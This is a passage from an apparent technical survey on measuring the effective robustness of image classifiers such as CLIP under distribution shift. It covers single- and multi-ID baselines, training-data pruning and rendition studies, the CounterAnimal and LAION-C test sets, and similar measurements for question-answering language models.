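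| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 2.55 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 2.60 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.23 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.88 | 2.38 |

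The fit improves most for LAION on ImageNet-R, where R² rises from 0.216 to 0.982 and the average error falls from 9.23 points to 1.32. ImageNet accuracy alone predicts very little in this case, because an ImageNet model and a LAION model with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ by about 20 points on ImageNet-R.

Any variable that separates the two groups would raise R² here, even a yes-or-no variable for whether a model was trained on LAION. The models trained on mixtures provide better evidence that LAION accuracy itself is informative. They were all trained on some LAION images, in varying proportions, so the yes-or-no variable would have the same value for all of them. But adding LAION accuracy to the baseline reduces the standard deviation of their ImageNet-R scores from 8.43 points to 1.32.

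The fit improves much less on ObjectNet. In the LAION comparison, R² rises from 0.849 to 0.906, and the average error falls by only half a point. Most of the remaining error comes from the ImageNet models, whose scores have a standard deviation of more than 4 points with either baseline. In the YFCC comparison, the published figures imply an average error of about 3.7 points for the ImageNet models, compared with 0.95 for the mixtures. Web accuracy can account for differences between the groups, but the ImageNet models differ from each other for some other reason.

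Shi and colleagues do not explain this scatter. One possible cause is the type of model, since their ImageNet group contains standard classifiers, vision transformers and CLIP models trained on template captions. But Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on all of ImageNet with such captions behaves like an equivalent classifier, so a difference between CLIP models and the rest is a less likely explanation. Another possible cause is low accuracy. Some of the models were trained on as little as 5% of ImageNet, and *Accuracy on the Line* had found that weak classifiers deviate from the trend on ObjectNet.

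The plane can improve the fit overall but predict one group of models less accurately than the line does. On ImageNet-Sketch in the YFCC comparison, the root-mean-square error for the 36 ImageNet models is about 2.3 points with the line and 2.6 with the plane, so the line is better for evaluating only those models.

### OpenCLIP and the step from 15 million pairs to 400 million

Shi and colleagues also scored models that they had not used to fit the planes. The next table gives these models' average effective robustness under both evaluations, followed by their multi-ID score on each test set.

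| Models | Web data | Average, single-ID | Average, multi-ID | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 | −0.33 | +3.12 | +2.49 | −0.22 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 | +0.38 | +7.49 | −1.31 | −1.35 |
| CLIP, from Mu and colleagues | YFCC | +5.35 | −1.34 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −4.16 | +1.49 |
| SLIP | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 | −0.12 | +5.75 | +2.11 | +5.02 |
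| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | +0.77 | −1.82 | +3.16 | −3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | LAION | −1.29 | +2.01 | +0.51 | +2.27 | +7.50 | −2.26 |
| Fine-tuned, with WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.30 | +1.63 | +1.05 | +1.76 | +4.41 | −0.68 |
| Fine-tuned, with WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.29 | +4.68 | +0.81 | +7.40 | +10.21 | +0.31 |

The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION show the largest change. With ImageNet as the only ID test set, their effective robustness is +39.80 points on ImageNet-R and +38.92 on ImageNet-Sketch. Under the multi-ID evaluation, these values fall to +7.49 and −1.31, and the average over four test sets falls from 22.59 to 1.30. That average is low partly because positive and negative values cancel.

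The OpenCLIP models' +7.49 on ImageNet-R is nearly eight standard deviations above the average of the LAION models in the fit (−0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.05). However, the OpenCLIP models amount to one observation, because they are all ViT-B/32 networks trained on LAION-400M and their scores are very similar (a standard deviation of at most 0.23 points).

The score also depends on extrapolation. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane with models trained on at most about 15 million image-text pairs, while the OpenCLIP models were trained on 400 million. The OpenCLIP documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, reports an ImageNet accuracy of 62.9% for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and 32.7% for a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M. The best CLIP model that Fang and colleagues list for YFCC-15M reaches 37.9%. The more accurate models in the fit were trained partly or entirely on ImageNet,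 so the fit probably includes few models, if any, that match OpenCLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION images.

Small errors in the plane's slope cause larger prediction errors for models farther from those used to fit it. A score of 7.49 points corresponds to at least 0.3 logits. If the weight on LAION accuracy were off by 0.2, the prediction for a model 1.5 logits beyond the fitted ones would be off by 0.3 logits. The plane predicts the same models' ImageNet-V2 accuracy to within 0.4 points, so extrapolation does not fail everywhere. But the weights differ for each OOD test set, so a good prediction on ImageNet-V2 does not guarantee one on ImageNet-R.

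Prior exposure to the LAION test images would instead lower the score, so the OpenCLIP models' real advantage on ImageNet-R could also exceed 7.49 points.

The two sets of CLIP models trained on YFCC suggest how large the errors can be. On ImageNet-Sketch, OpenCLIP's models score +2.49 and those of Mu and colleagues score −4.16. Both groups applied the same method to the same collection, but their results differ by 6.7 points, about as much as the OpenCLIP advantage in question. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no better effective robustness once the evaluation controls for all the ID accuracies. The evidence supports this well for models trained on 15 million pairs. For larger models, the evidence comes from a single training set and architecture, and one of the four test sets is a clear exception.

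### Fine-tuned models, WiSE-FT and SLIP

Shi and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to their own CLIP models, training them on ImageNet for 50,000 steps at two learning rates. The fine-tuned LAION models have an average effective robustness of −1.29 under the single-ID evaluation but +2.01 under the multi-ID evaluation, with +7.50 on ImageNet-Sketch. In the LAION comparison, the baseline predicts sketch accuracy largely from LAION accuracy, which fine-tuning on ImageNet probably raises little or even lowers. The baseline would then underestimate the sketch accuracy of any model that still recognizes drawings well but gains accuracy mainly on ImageNet.

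WiSE-FT averages a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, here in equal parts. It still looks better than ordinary fine-tuning when both training distributions are controlled for, but by much less. Across all four test sets, it adds 2.7 points of effective robustness for LAION models and 1.9 for YFCC models, compared with 9.6 and 4.3 under the single-ID evaluation. The LAION models with averaged weights keep +4.68 points on average and +10.21 on ImageNet-Sketch, but ordinary fine-tuned models already score +7.50 on ImageNet-Sketch, so averaging adds only 2.7 points there.

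SLIP keeps 3.19 points of effective robustness when both training distributions are controlled for. The fairest comparison is with the CLIP models that Mu and colleagues trained on the same YFCC-15M data. SLIP leads them by 5.2 points in the single-ID evaluation and by 4.5 in the multi-ID evaluation, so adding the second test set reduces the lead only slightly. The remaining lead is uneven across test sets, at under a point on ImageNet-V2 and 7.6 points on ImageNet-R, where SLIP's scores have a standard deviation of 4.8.

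If these gains are real, changing the training method can produce effective robustness without a new source of images. That would conflict with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that almost all effective robustness comes from the training distribution. Shi and colleagues do not claim this, because SLIP also trains on altered copies of the images, so accuracy on unaltered YFCC images may not cover everything a SLIP model has learned to recognise. A baseline that omits accuracy on the altered images could be biased in the same way as one that omits web accuracy.

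WiSE-FT produces its final weights by averaging two models, so the averaged model has no training distribution of its own. This concern seems weaker than the one about SLIP, because the two models learned only from the web data and ImageNet, and both ID test sets still measure what the averaged model can do. However, ordinary fine-tuned models also score high on ImageNet-Sketch, which suggests that the plane fits poorly for any model trained on the two datasets one after the other, whereas the models used to fit the plane were trained on both at once.

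### Rankings of models with the same training data

When all the models are trained on the same data, an evaluator can use either baseline, but the two often rank the models differently. The table shows Kendall's τ between the two rankings. The single-ID ranking uses the test set that matches the models' training data.

| Ranked models | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
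| ImageNet models, in the YFCC comparison | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YFCC models | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet models, in the LAION comparison | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LAION models | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

These values are easier to interpret as counts of model pairs. The 14 LAION models form 91 pairs, and a τ of −0.49 on ImageNet-V2 means that the two evaluations agree on which model is more robust in 23 pairs and disagree in 68. For the 13 YFCC models on the same test set, they agree in 40 pairs and disagree in 38, which is no better than chance.

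Rankings tend to be more stable where the models differ more, as the ImageNet models do on ObjectNet. But closeness to the plane does not explain every low value of τ. The LAION models have a larger spread on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R, yet τ is negative on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.65 on ImageNet-R.

In the CIFAR comparison, τ for the CIFAR-10 models is 0.96 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.67 on CIFAR-10.2 and 0.81 on CINIC-10. For the ImageNet models, it is only 0.17, 0.15 and 0.49, probably because CIFAR-10 is itself a shifted test set for a network trained only on ImageNet. Suppose two such networks have equal ImageNet accuracy, but one does better on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. That network is more robust under the single-ID evaluation, but the multi-ID evaluation predicts its higher CIFAR-10.2 accuracy from its higher CIFAR-10 accuracy.

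Controlling for a second test set can thus hide a real difference in robustness when none of the models trained on that distribution. This supports the advice of Shi and colleagues to use both evaluations for models that share a training set. If the two rankings differ, a claim that one model is more robust than another depends on the choice of baseline.

### Which earlier results change

The results that change most come from comparing ImageNet-trained models with zero-shot web-trained models using only ImageNet as the ID test set. Comparisons within one training set keep their single-ID scores, including the 2020 results for robustness interventions on networks trained only on ImageNet. Comparisons of two training methods on the same web images, as Fang and colleagues did with YFCC, should also change less, because ImageNet accuracy alone is less likely to favour one method.

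The multi-ID evaluation changes the explanation for a model's OOD accuracy but not the accuracy itself. The OpenCLIP models still classify about 40 percentage points more of ImageNet-R correctly than the line predicts from their ImageNet accuracy, but the evaluation attributes about 32 of those points to their accuracy on LAION images. A user who needs to classify paintings and toys should still prefer the OpenCLIP models to a model trained on ImageNet with equal ImageNet accuracy.

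Wang and colleagues and Crabbé and colleagues later reported that CLIP has effective robustness. Their findings do not contradict these results, because both groups still used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set. On that measure, Crabbé and colleagues found that web-trained models kept a significant but smaller advantage after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

Crabbé and colleagues used a second measure, average accuracy on five shifted test sets divided by ImageNet accuracy. This ratio is typically below 50% for ImageNet-trained models. But it has the same bias as the single-ID score, because web-trained models have relatively low ImageNet accuracy, which raises their ratio.

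## Whether web data brings robustness or familiarity with the test images

Fang and colleagues concluded that web data makes CLIP robust. Shi and colleagues found that web-trained models have almost no effective robustness once the baseline function includes accuracy on web images. The findings are compatible because Fang and colleagues compared models at equal ImageNet accuracy, while Shi and colleagues also held accuracy on web images equal.

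Training data can determine OOD accuracy, and web accuracy can also predict it, if models learn abilities from web data that help on both web images and shifted images. For example, web data may include chairs from odd angles, chairs in cluttered rooms and drawings of chairs. A model trained on it will then recognise more images in a web test set, and also more in ObjectNet or ImageNet-Sketch.

A near-zero multi-ID score is consistent with two explanations of these abilities. The model may have learned to recognise objects so well that it can recognise them in kinds of image it has never seen, which is robustness in the usual sense. Or it may have seen so many drawings that drawings are no longer a distribution shift for it, which is better described as familiarity.

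### The over-control objection

Controlling for the wrong variable can bias a comparison, just as leaving out a relevant one can. If a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, a study that compares only patients with equal blood pressure would find no benefit, because it removes the drug's effect on blood pressure from the comparison. Statisticians call this over-control. The multi-ID evaluation has the same problem if web data raises OOD accuracy through abilities that also raise web accuracy.

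LAION contains many drawings and other renditions, and the caption search that produced the LAION test set does not exclude them. Accuracy on that test set may therefore partly measure the same skill that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test.

An invented example shows how large this direct effect could be. Two models each recognise 60% of photographs, but one recognises 20% of drawings and the other 50%. If 14% of the web test set consists of drawings, their web accuracies are 54.4% and 58.6%. The 30-point gap on drawings produces a gap of about 4 points in web accuracy. To predict the whole 30 points from that difference, the plane would need an implausibly large weight of about 8 on the logit of web accuracy.

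The plane's weight on LAION accuracy could reflect the benefit of having trained on drawings even if the test set held no drawings. Among Shi and colleagues' models, those trained on a larger share of LAION data have higher LAION accuracy and have also seen more drawings.

A defender of the method can reply that effective robustness is meant to compare models at equal accuracy on familiar data, not to measure the total benefit of a training set. On this view, the method is supposed to set aside the part of that benefit that web accuracy predicts. A model that recognises many sketches still recognises them, whatever its effective robustness score.

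Which side is right depends on the question. Holding web accuracy fixed gives the wrong answer for someone deciding whether to train on web data, because they need to know the total effect. It is the right approach for finding out whether a model handles unfamiliar images better than its accuracy on familiar ones suggests, but that question only makes sense if the OOD images really are unfamiliar. If a model has trained on millions of sketches, ImageNet-Sketch is close to being another ID test set for it. Shi and colleagues used the same OOD test sets as earlier studies, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether these sets are still OOD for models trained on large web collections.

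More regression on the same accuracies cannot settle this. Researchers have instead changed the training data or built new test sets.

### Removing the training images closest to the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without the web images that most resemble the test images. They measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between the vectors that a trained CLIP network produces for two images. Images with high similarity tend to share both content and style.

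By this measure, LAION-400M is closer to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than ImageNet's training set is. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. More of ImageNet's own validation images have a near duplicate in its training set (2.67%) than in LAION-400M (0.14%).

CLIP also does better on test images that have close neighbours in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation could have another cause, since common and easily drawn objects are probably easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

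Retraining gives stronger evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates or near duplicates, and retrained models after removing 50, 100 or 150 million images. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to the test set than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the least similar images did little harm. Models trained on a selected set of 100 million images were roughly as accurate as those trained on all 200 million.

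These cuts were too broad to isolate the images that give LAION its advantage over ImageNet. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used ImageNet as the standard:

1. For each test image, find its highest similarity to any image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.

After this pruning, no remaining LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image is. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images, with template captions, to every version of the dataset so that the nearest similarities would match. They then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version.

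| Training data | LAION images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% |
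| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4. Both drops are larger than the apparent noise. One sign of that noise is that ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.1 points after the pruning for ImageNet-R, with no obvious cause.

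CLIP kept most of its lead after pruning. At 68.3% ImageNet accuracy, the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the pruned model scored 44.8%. The lead over the line was about 36 points before pruning and 31 after, so the closest images account for roughly 15% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that similarity between training and test images explains only part of the lead, and suggest that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data. The 31 points are still a single-ID score, though, so they include any bias from leaving out accuracy on web data.

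LAION is hardly closer to ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 than ImageNet is, so there was little to prune for these two test sets. Any advantage that web-trained models have on them must come from something other than training images that closely resemble the test images.

The pruning also left many related images in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore do not claim to have measured performance on an entirely unfamiliar style. To do that, they would have to decide whether each training image belongs to the style, including hard cases such as tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs.

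### Separating photographs from drawings

Several of the same researchers attempted this a year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION-200M images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Photographs and realistic computer-generated images that keep fine texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, images consisting mainly of text and other mixed cases were labelled ambiguous.

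The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and applied them to the whole collection. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correctly classified. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the rest, almost two thirds of the collection, because their classification was too uncertain.

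Even at 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural may not be natural. If some of these are drawings, a model trained on LAION-Natural is more accurate on drawings than it would be without them.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size and compared their average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets. The table gives the results after they removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

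| Training data (57 million images) | Renditions in the training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with some images replaced | 13 million | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | An estimated 8% to 14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on natural images. In several test sets, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images are of the wrong kind, either natural images in a rendition set or renditions in a natural set. The LAION-Natural model scored 22.0% on the original rendition sets, four points higher than on the cleaned ones.

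The pattern was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, a model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. The researchers expect this to hold for larger datasets. The stable ratio supports that expectation, but many CLIP models were trained on several times more data than the largest set tested.

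With ImageNet as the only ID test set, the LAION-Natural models had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as other LAION-trained models. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, their effective robustness was by far the lowest among the LAION-trained models. The researchers say the LAION-Natural models generalise to renditions similarly to ImageNet-trained models.

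Natural images still help models recognise drawings, but they help much more when the training set also includes drawings. When the researchers added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes, the models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

### Why the two results are compatible

The 2024 paper's measurements do not conflict with those of the pruning study, because the two experiments removed different images, although the paper presents its findings as a direct challenge to that study. After pruning for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the training images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% in LAION-200M and 0.4% in ImageNet. The pruning removed only about a quarter of the clearly identifiable renditions.

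A model trained on the pruned data could not have seen a close match for a particular test sketch of a dog. But it had seen about 12 million other renditions, from which it could learn how drawings represent fur, legs and outlines. A LAION-Natural model had almost no such material. Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings therefore comes from experience with drawings in general, and little from near copies of the test images. The second study undermines the suggestion that scale and diversity alone taught CLIP to recognise an unfamiliar style.

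These results also strengthen the over-control objection for drawings. Models trained on LAION-Natural and on the random LAION sample scored within 3 points of each other on natural images but 22 points apart on renditions. A baseline using only accuracy on photographs would predict similar accuracy on drawings for both and be badly wrong for at least one. Since skill with web photographs cannot explain why LAION accuracy predicts ImageNet-R accuracy so closely in the multi-ID evaluation, a more likely reason is that the fitted models with more LAION data had also seen more drawings. If so, a LAION-Natural model would probably fall well below the plane.

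Familiarity with the test images is a less likely explanation for the near-zero multi-ID scores on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Drawings in the training data make little difference on these shifts, and LAION has few unusually close matches to either test set.

### Backgrounds that mislead web-trained models

Every OOD test set for ImageNet models in the comparisons so far used ImageNet as its reference point. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test set, CounterAnimal, around the errors of a web-trained model. It tests whether a model uses the background to help identify the animal.

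They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs for each animal class from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They discarded unclear or wrongly labelled photographs and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the classes for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the "hard" group. The final dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

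The CLIP model used to select the groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset it lost 30.2 points, but this figure exaggerates the problem because the model's own errors determined the groups. Other CLIP models, which are a better test, lost between 9 and 24 points, and networks trained on ImageNet lost between 8 and 20.

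The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet-trained models that have nearly the same accuracy on the easy group, which is fairer than comparing raw drops in accuracy.

| CLIP model and its training data | Easy / hard | ImageNet-trained model | Easy / hard | CLIP's difference on the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% / 52.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% / 56.1% | −4.0 points |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% / 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% / 56.1% | +0.4 points |
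| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% / 63.3% | ResNet-50 | 81.4% / 66.1% | −2.8 points |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% / 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% / 75.0% | −4.7 points |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% / 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% / 81.5% | −1.6 points |

When models are compared at equal accuracy on the easy photographs, CLIP loses the advantage it has on natural shifts and often does slightly worse than ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet models are more robust to the background clues in CounterAnimal. That is true for this dataset, but the way its photographs were selected favours such a result. CLIP models trained on similar data probably share many errors, so photographs that mislead one of them will tend to mislead the others. ImageNet models would look better on such photographs even if they relied on backgrounds just as much in general. The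 researchers acknowledge this bias and consider it necessary for finding CLIP's weaknesses. Their results show that web-trained models have learned misleading clues of their own, but not which kind of training leads to more reliance on backgrounds overall.

The background may not be the whole cause of the drop either. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or harder to tell from its surroundings, which would explain why ImageNet models also lose accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background clues cannot fully explain CounterAnimal's gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that avoids this difficulty by putting objects from 33 classes on the same set of generated backgrounds, so that the object stays the same while its surroundings change. However, this shift is synthetic.

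Larger networks lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind helped less. The drop for a ViT-L/14 was 17.6 points when it was trained on LAION-400M and 16.0 when it was trained on LAION-2B, but only 9.4 with the more strictly filtered DataComp-1B. Part of the improvement with DataComp-1B reflects higher overall accuracy, but Wang, Lin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness.

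They also give a theoretical reason why CLIP's training method does not prevent this. In their model, each image has a label of +1 or −1, an object feature and a background feature. The object feature has a mean equal to the label and standard deviation σ. The background feature has a mean of μ or −μ and standard deviation τ, and its sign agrees with the label in a share p of the training pairs. If p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, then for a large training set the error on images with a contradictory background is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

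κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²).

For σ = 1, μ = 2, τ = 0.5 and p very near 1, κ is −0.4. The model then misclassifies at least 66% of images whose background contradicts the label, which is worse than guessing. For images whose background matches the label, the theorem gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

The theorem covers only linear networks and does not compare CLIP with an ordinary classifier. To make that comparison, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on images of nine object classes, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and then tested them with the colours mixed up. The contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the contrastive loss does not explain CLIP's robustness.

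CLIP does better on other tests of misleading clues. *From What to How* (2025) examined how well CLIP separates true members of a class from images that only share a feature with it. CLIP was more robust to these false clues than linear classifiers were, but did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text inside images. The distractor images included 50 known dataset-specific artefacts as well as cases discovered in CLIP, so this test was less one-sided than CounterAnimal. Which kind of model looks more vulnerable seems to depend partly on which model's mistakes were used to build the test.

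*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal image representations, includes CounterAnimal. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs for a harsher test. In the training data, two similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, each appear against only one kind of background. Most of the test images swap those backgrounds, so a classifier that has learned the background instead of the animal will fail.

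### Distortions that are rare on the web

Familiarity is also a problem for synthetic test sets. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found blurred, noisy and compressed images. Training on LAION therefore exposes a model to many of the distortions that were new to ImageNet-trained models.

LAION-C replaces them with six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Each distortion is applied at five strengths to 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of about 131,000 test images.

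The evidence that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is remains suggestive but indirect. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and the spread of image vectors in two collections, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. But this distance compares whole collections, so a set made up only of sketches could also be far from LAION, even though LAION contains millions of drawings. Li, Klein and colleagues also point to the lower accuracy of models on LAION-C. That is weak evidence, because they had set the highest distortion strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance.

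Li, Klein and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best models matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, although people still did best on the strongest version of one distortion. The models and the people tended to make different mistakes. Li, Klein and colleagues see the models' performance as a change from a few years earlier, when people were far ahead, and as a sign that models have improved on images they were probably not trained on. The comparison uses the best model separately for each condition, so it does not show how a typical model performs.

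In one experiment, they directly estimated how much familiarity helps by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. The model had already been trained on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Effect on the image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
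| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the image from bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the image and shifts its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

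Fine-tuning raised the model's average accuracy on LAION-C from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. With LAION-C as the OOD test set and the undistorted images as the ID test set, the model's effective robustness would have risen by at least 30 points. But the fine-tuning had only taught it the distortions in the test, and an evaluator who didn't know about the fine-tuning could easily mistake the result for general robustness.

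The experiment was meant to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. Li, Klein and colleagues advise against training on such images except for analysis. LAION-C can serve as an OOD test set only for models that have not learned its distortions, and outsiders may be unable to check this if a model's training data is private.

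## The same measurement in language models

Work on language models has followed much the same course as work on images. Researchers first found that models' scores on two test sets fall on a line, then that some models lie above it, and later that the line's position depends on the training data.

### Question answering on new kinds of text

SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in an accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "1998" and the model answers "in 1998", it scores 67%.

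In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used SQuAD's procedure to collect questions on new Wikipedia articles and three other sources. They then tested over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on these questions. The slopes and R² values below are for straight lines fitted to raw F1 scores.

| New test set | Questions | Models' average drop in F1 | Slope | R² | People's drop in F1 |
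|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

The four sets differ only in the source of their passages, so differences in how crowd workers wrote the questions cannot explain the larger drops on Reddit and Amazon. Harder questions probably do not explain them either, because people's scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia set as on Amazon reviews. However, as in the ImageNet study, the human scores come from the researchers themselves, who each practised on 500 SQuAD questions first.

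The slope of 1.36 means that stronger models' scores drop less on Amazon reviews. One older model scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon reviews, while XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, scored 95.1 and 81.7. Using a probit scale improved the fit, as it had for images, raising R² on Amazon reviews from 0.89 to 0.94.

Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best model, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others showed little or no gain. SQuAD was the only reference test set, although it was just one of the models' six training datasets.

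### Fine-tuned, few-shot and zero-shot models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied effective robustness to text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). SQuAD was the ID test set, and the OOD score was the average F1 on 15 other datasets, whose material included exam questions, film plots and medical articles. They fitted the baseline on the logit scale to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

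Most choices made little difference to effective robustness:

- Three families of network with different architectures followed the same trend after fine-tuning.
- Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size had no strong correlation with effective robustness.
- Updating only a small share of the weights did not help noticeably, nor did two training methods designed for robustness.

The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Zero-shot models, which see only the passage and the question, were well above the line. Models that used in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights stay fixed, were also well above it. The effective robustness of fine-tuned GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model,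 but about the same on the other datasets.

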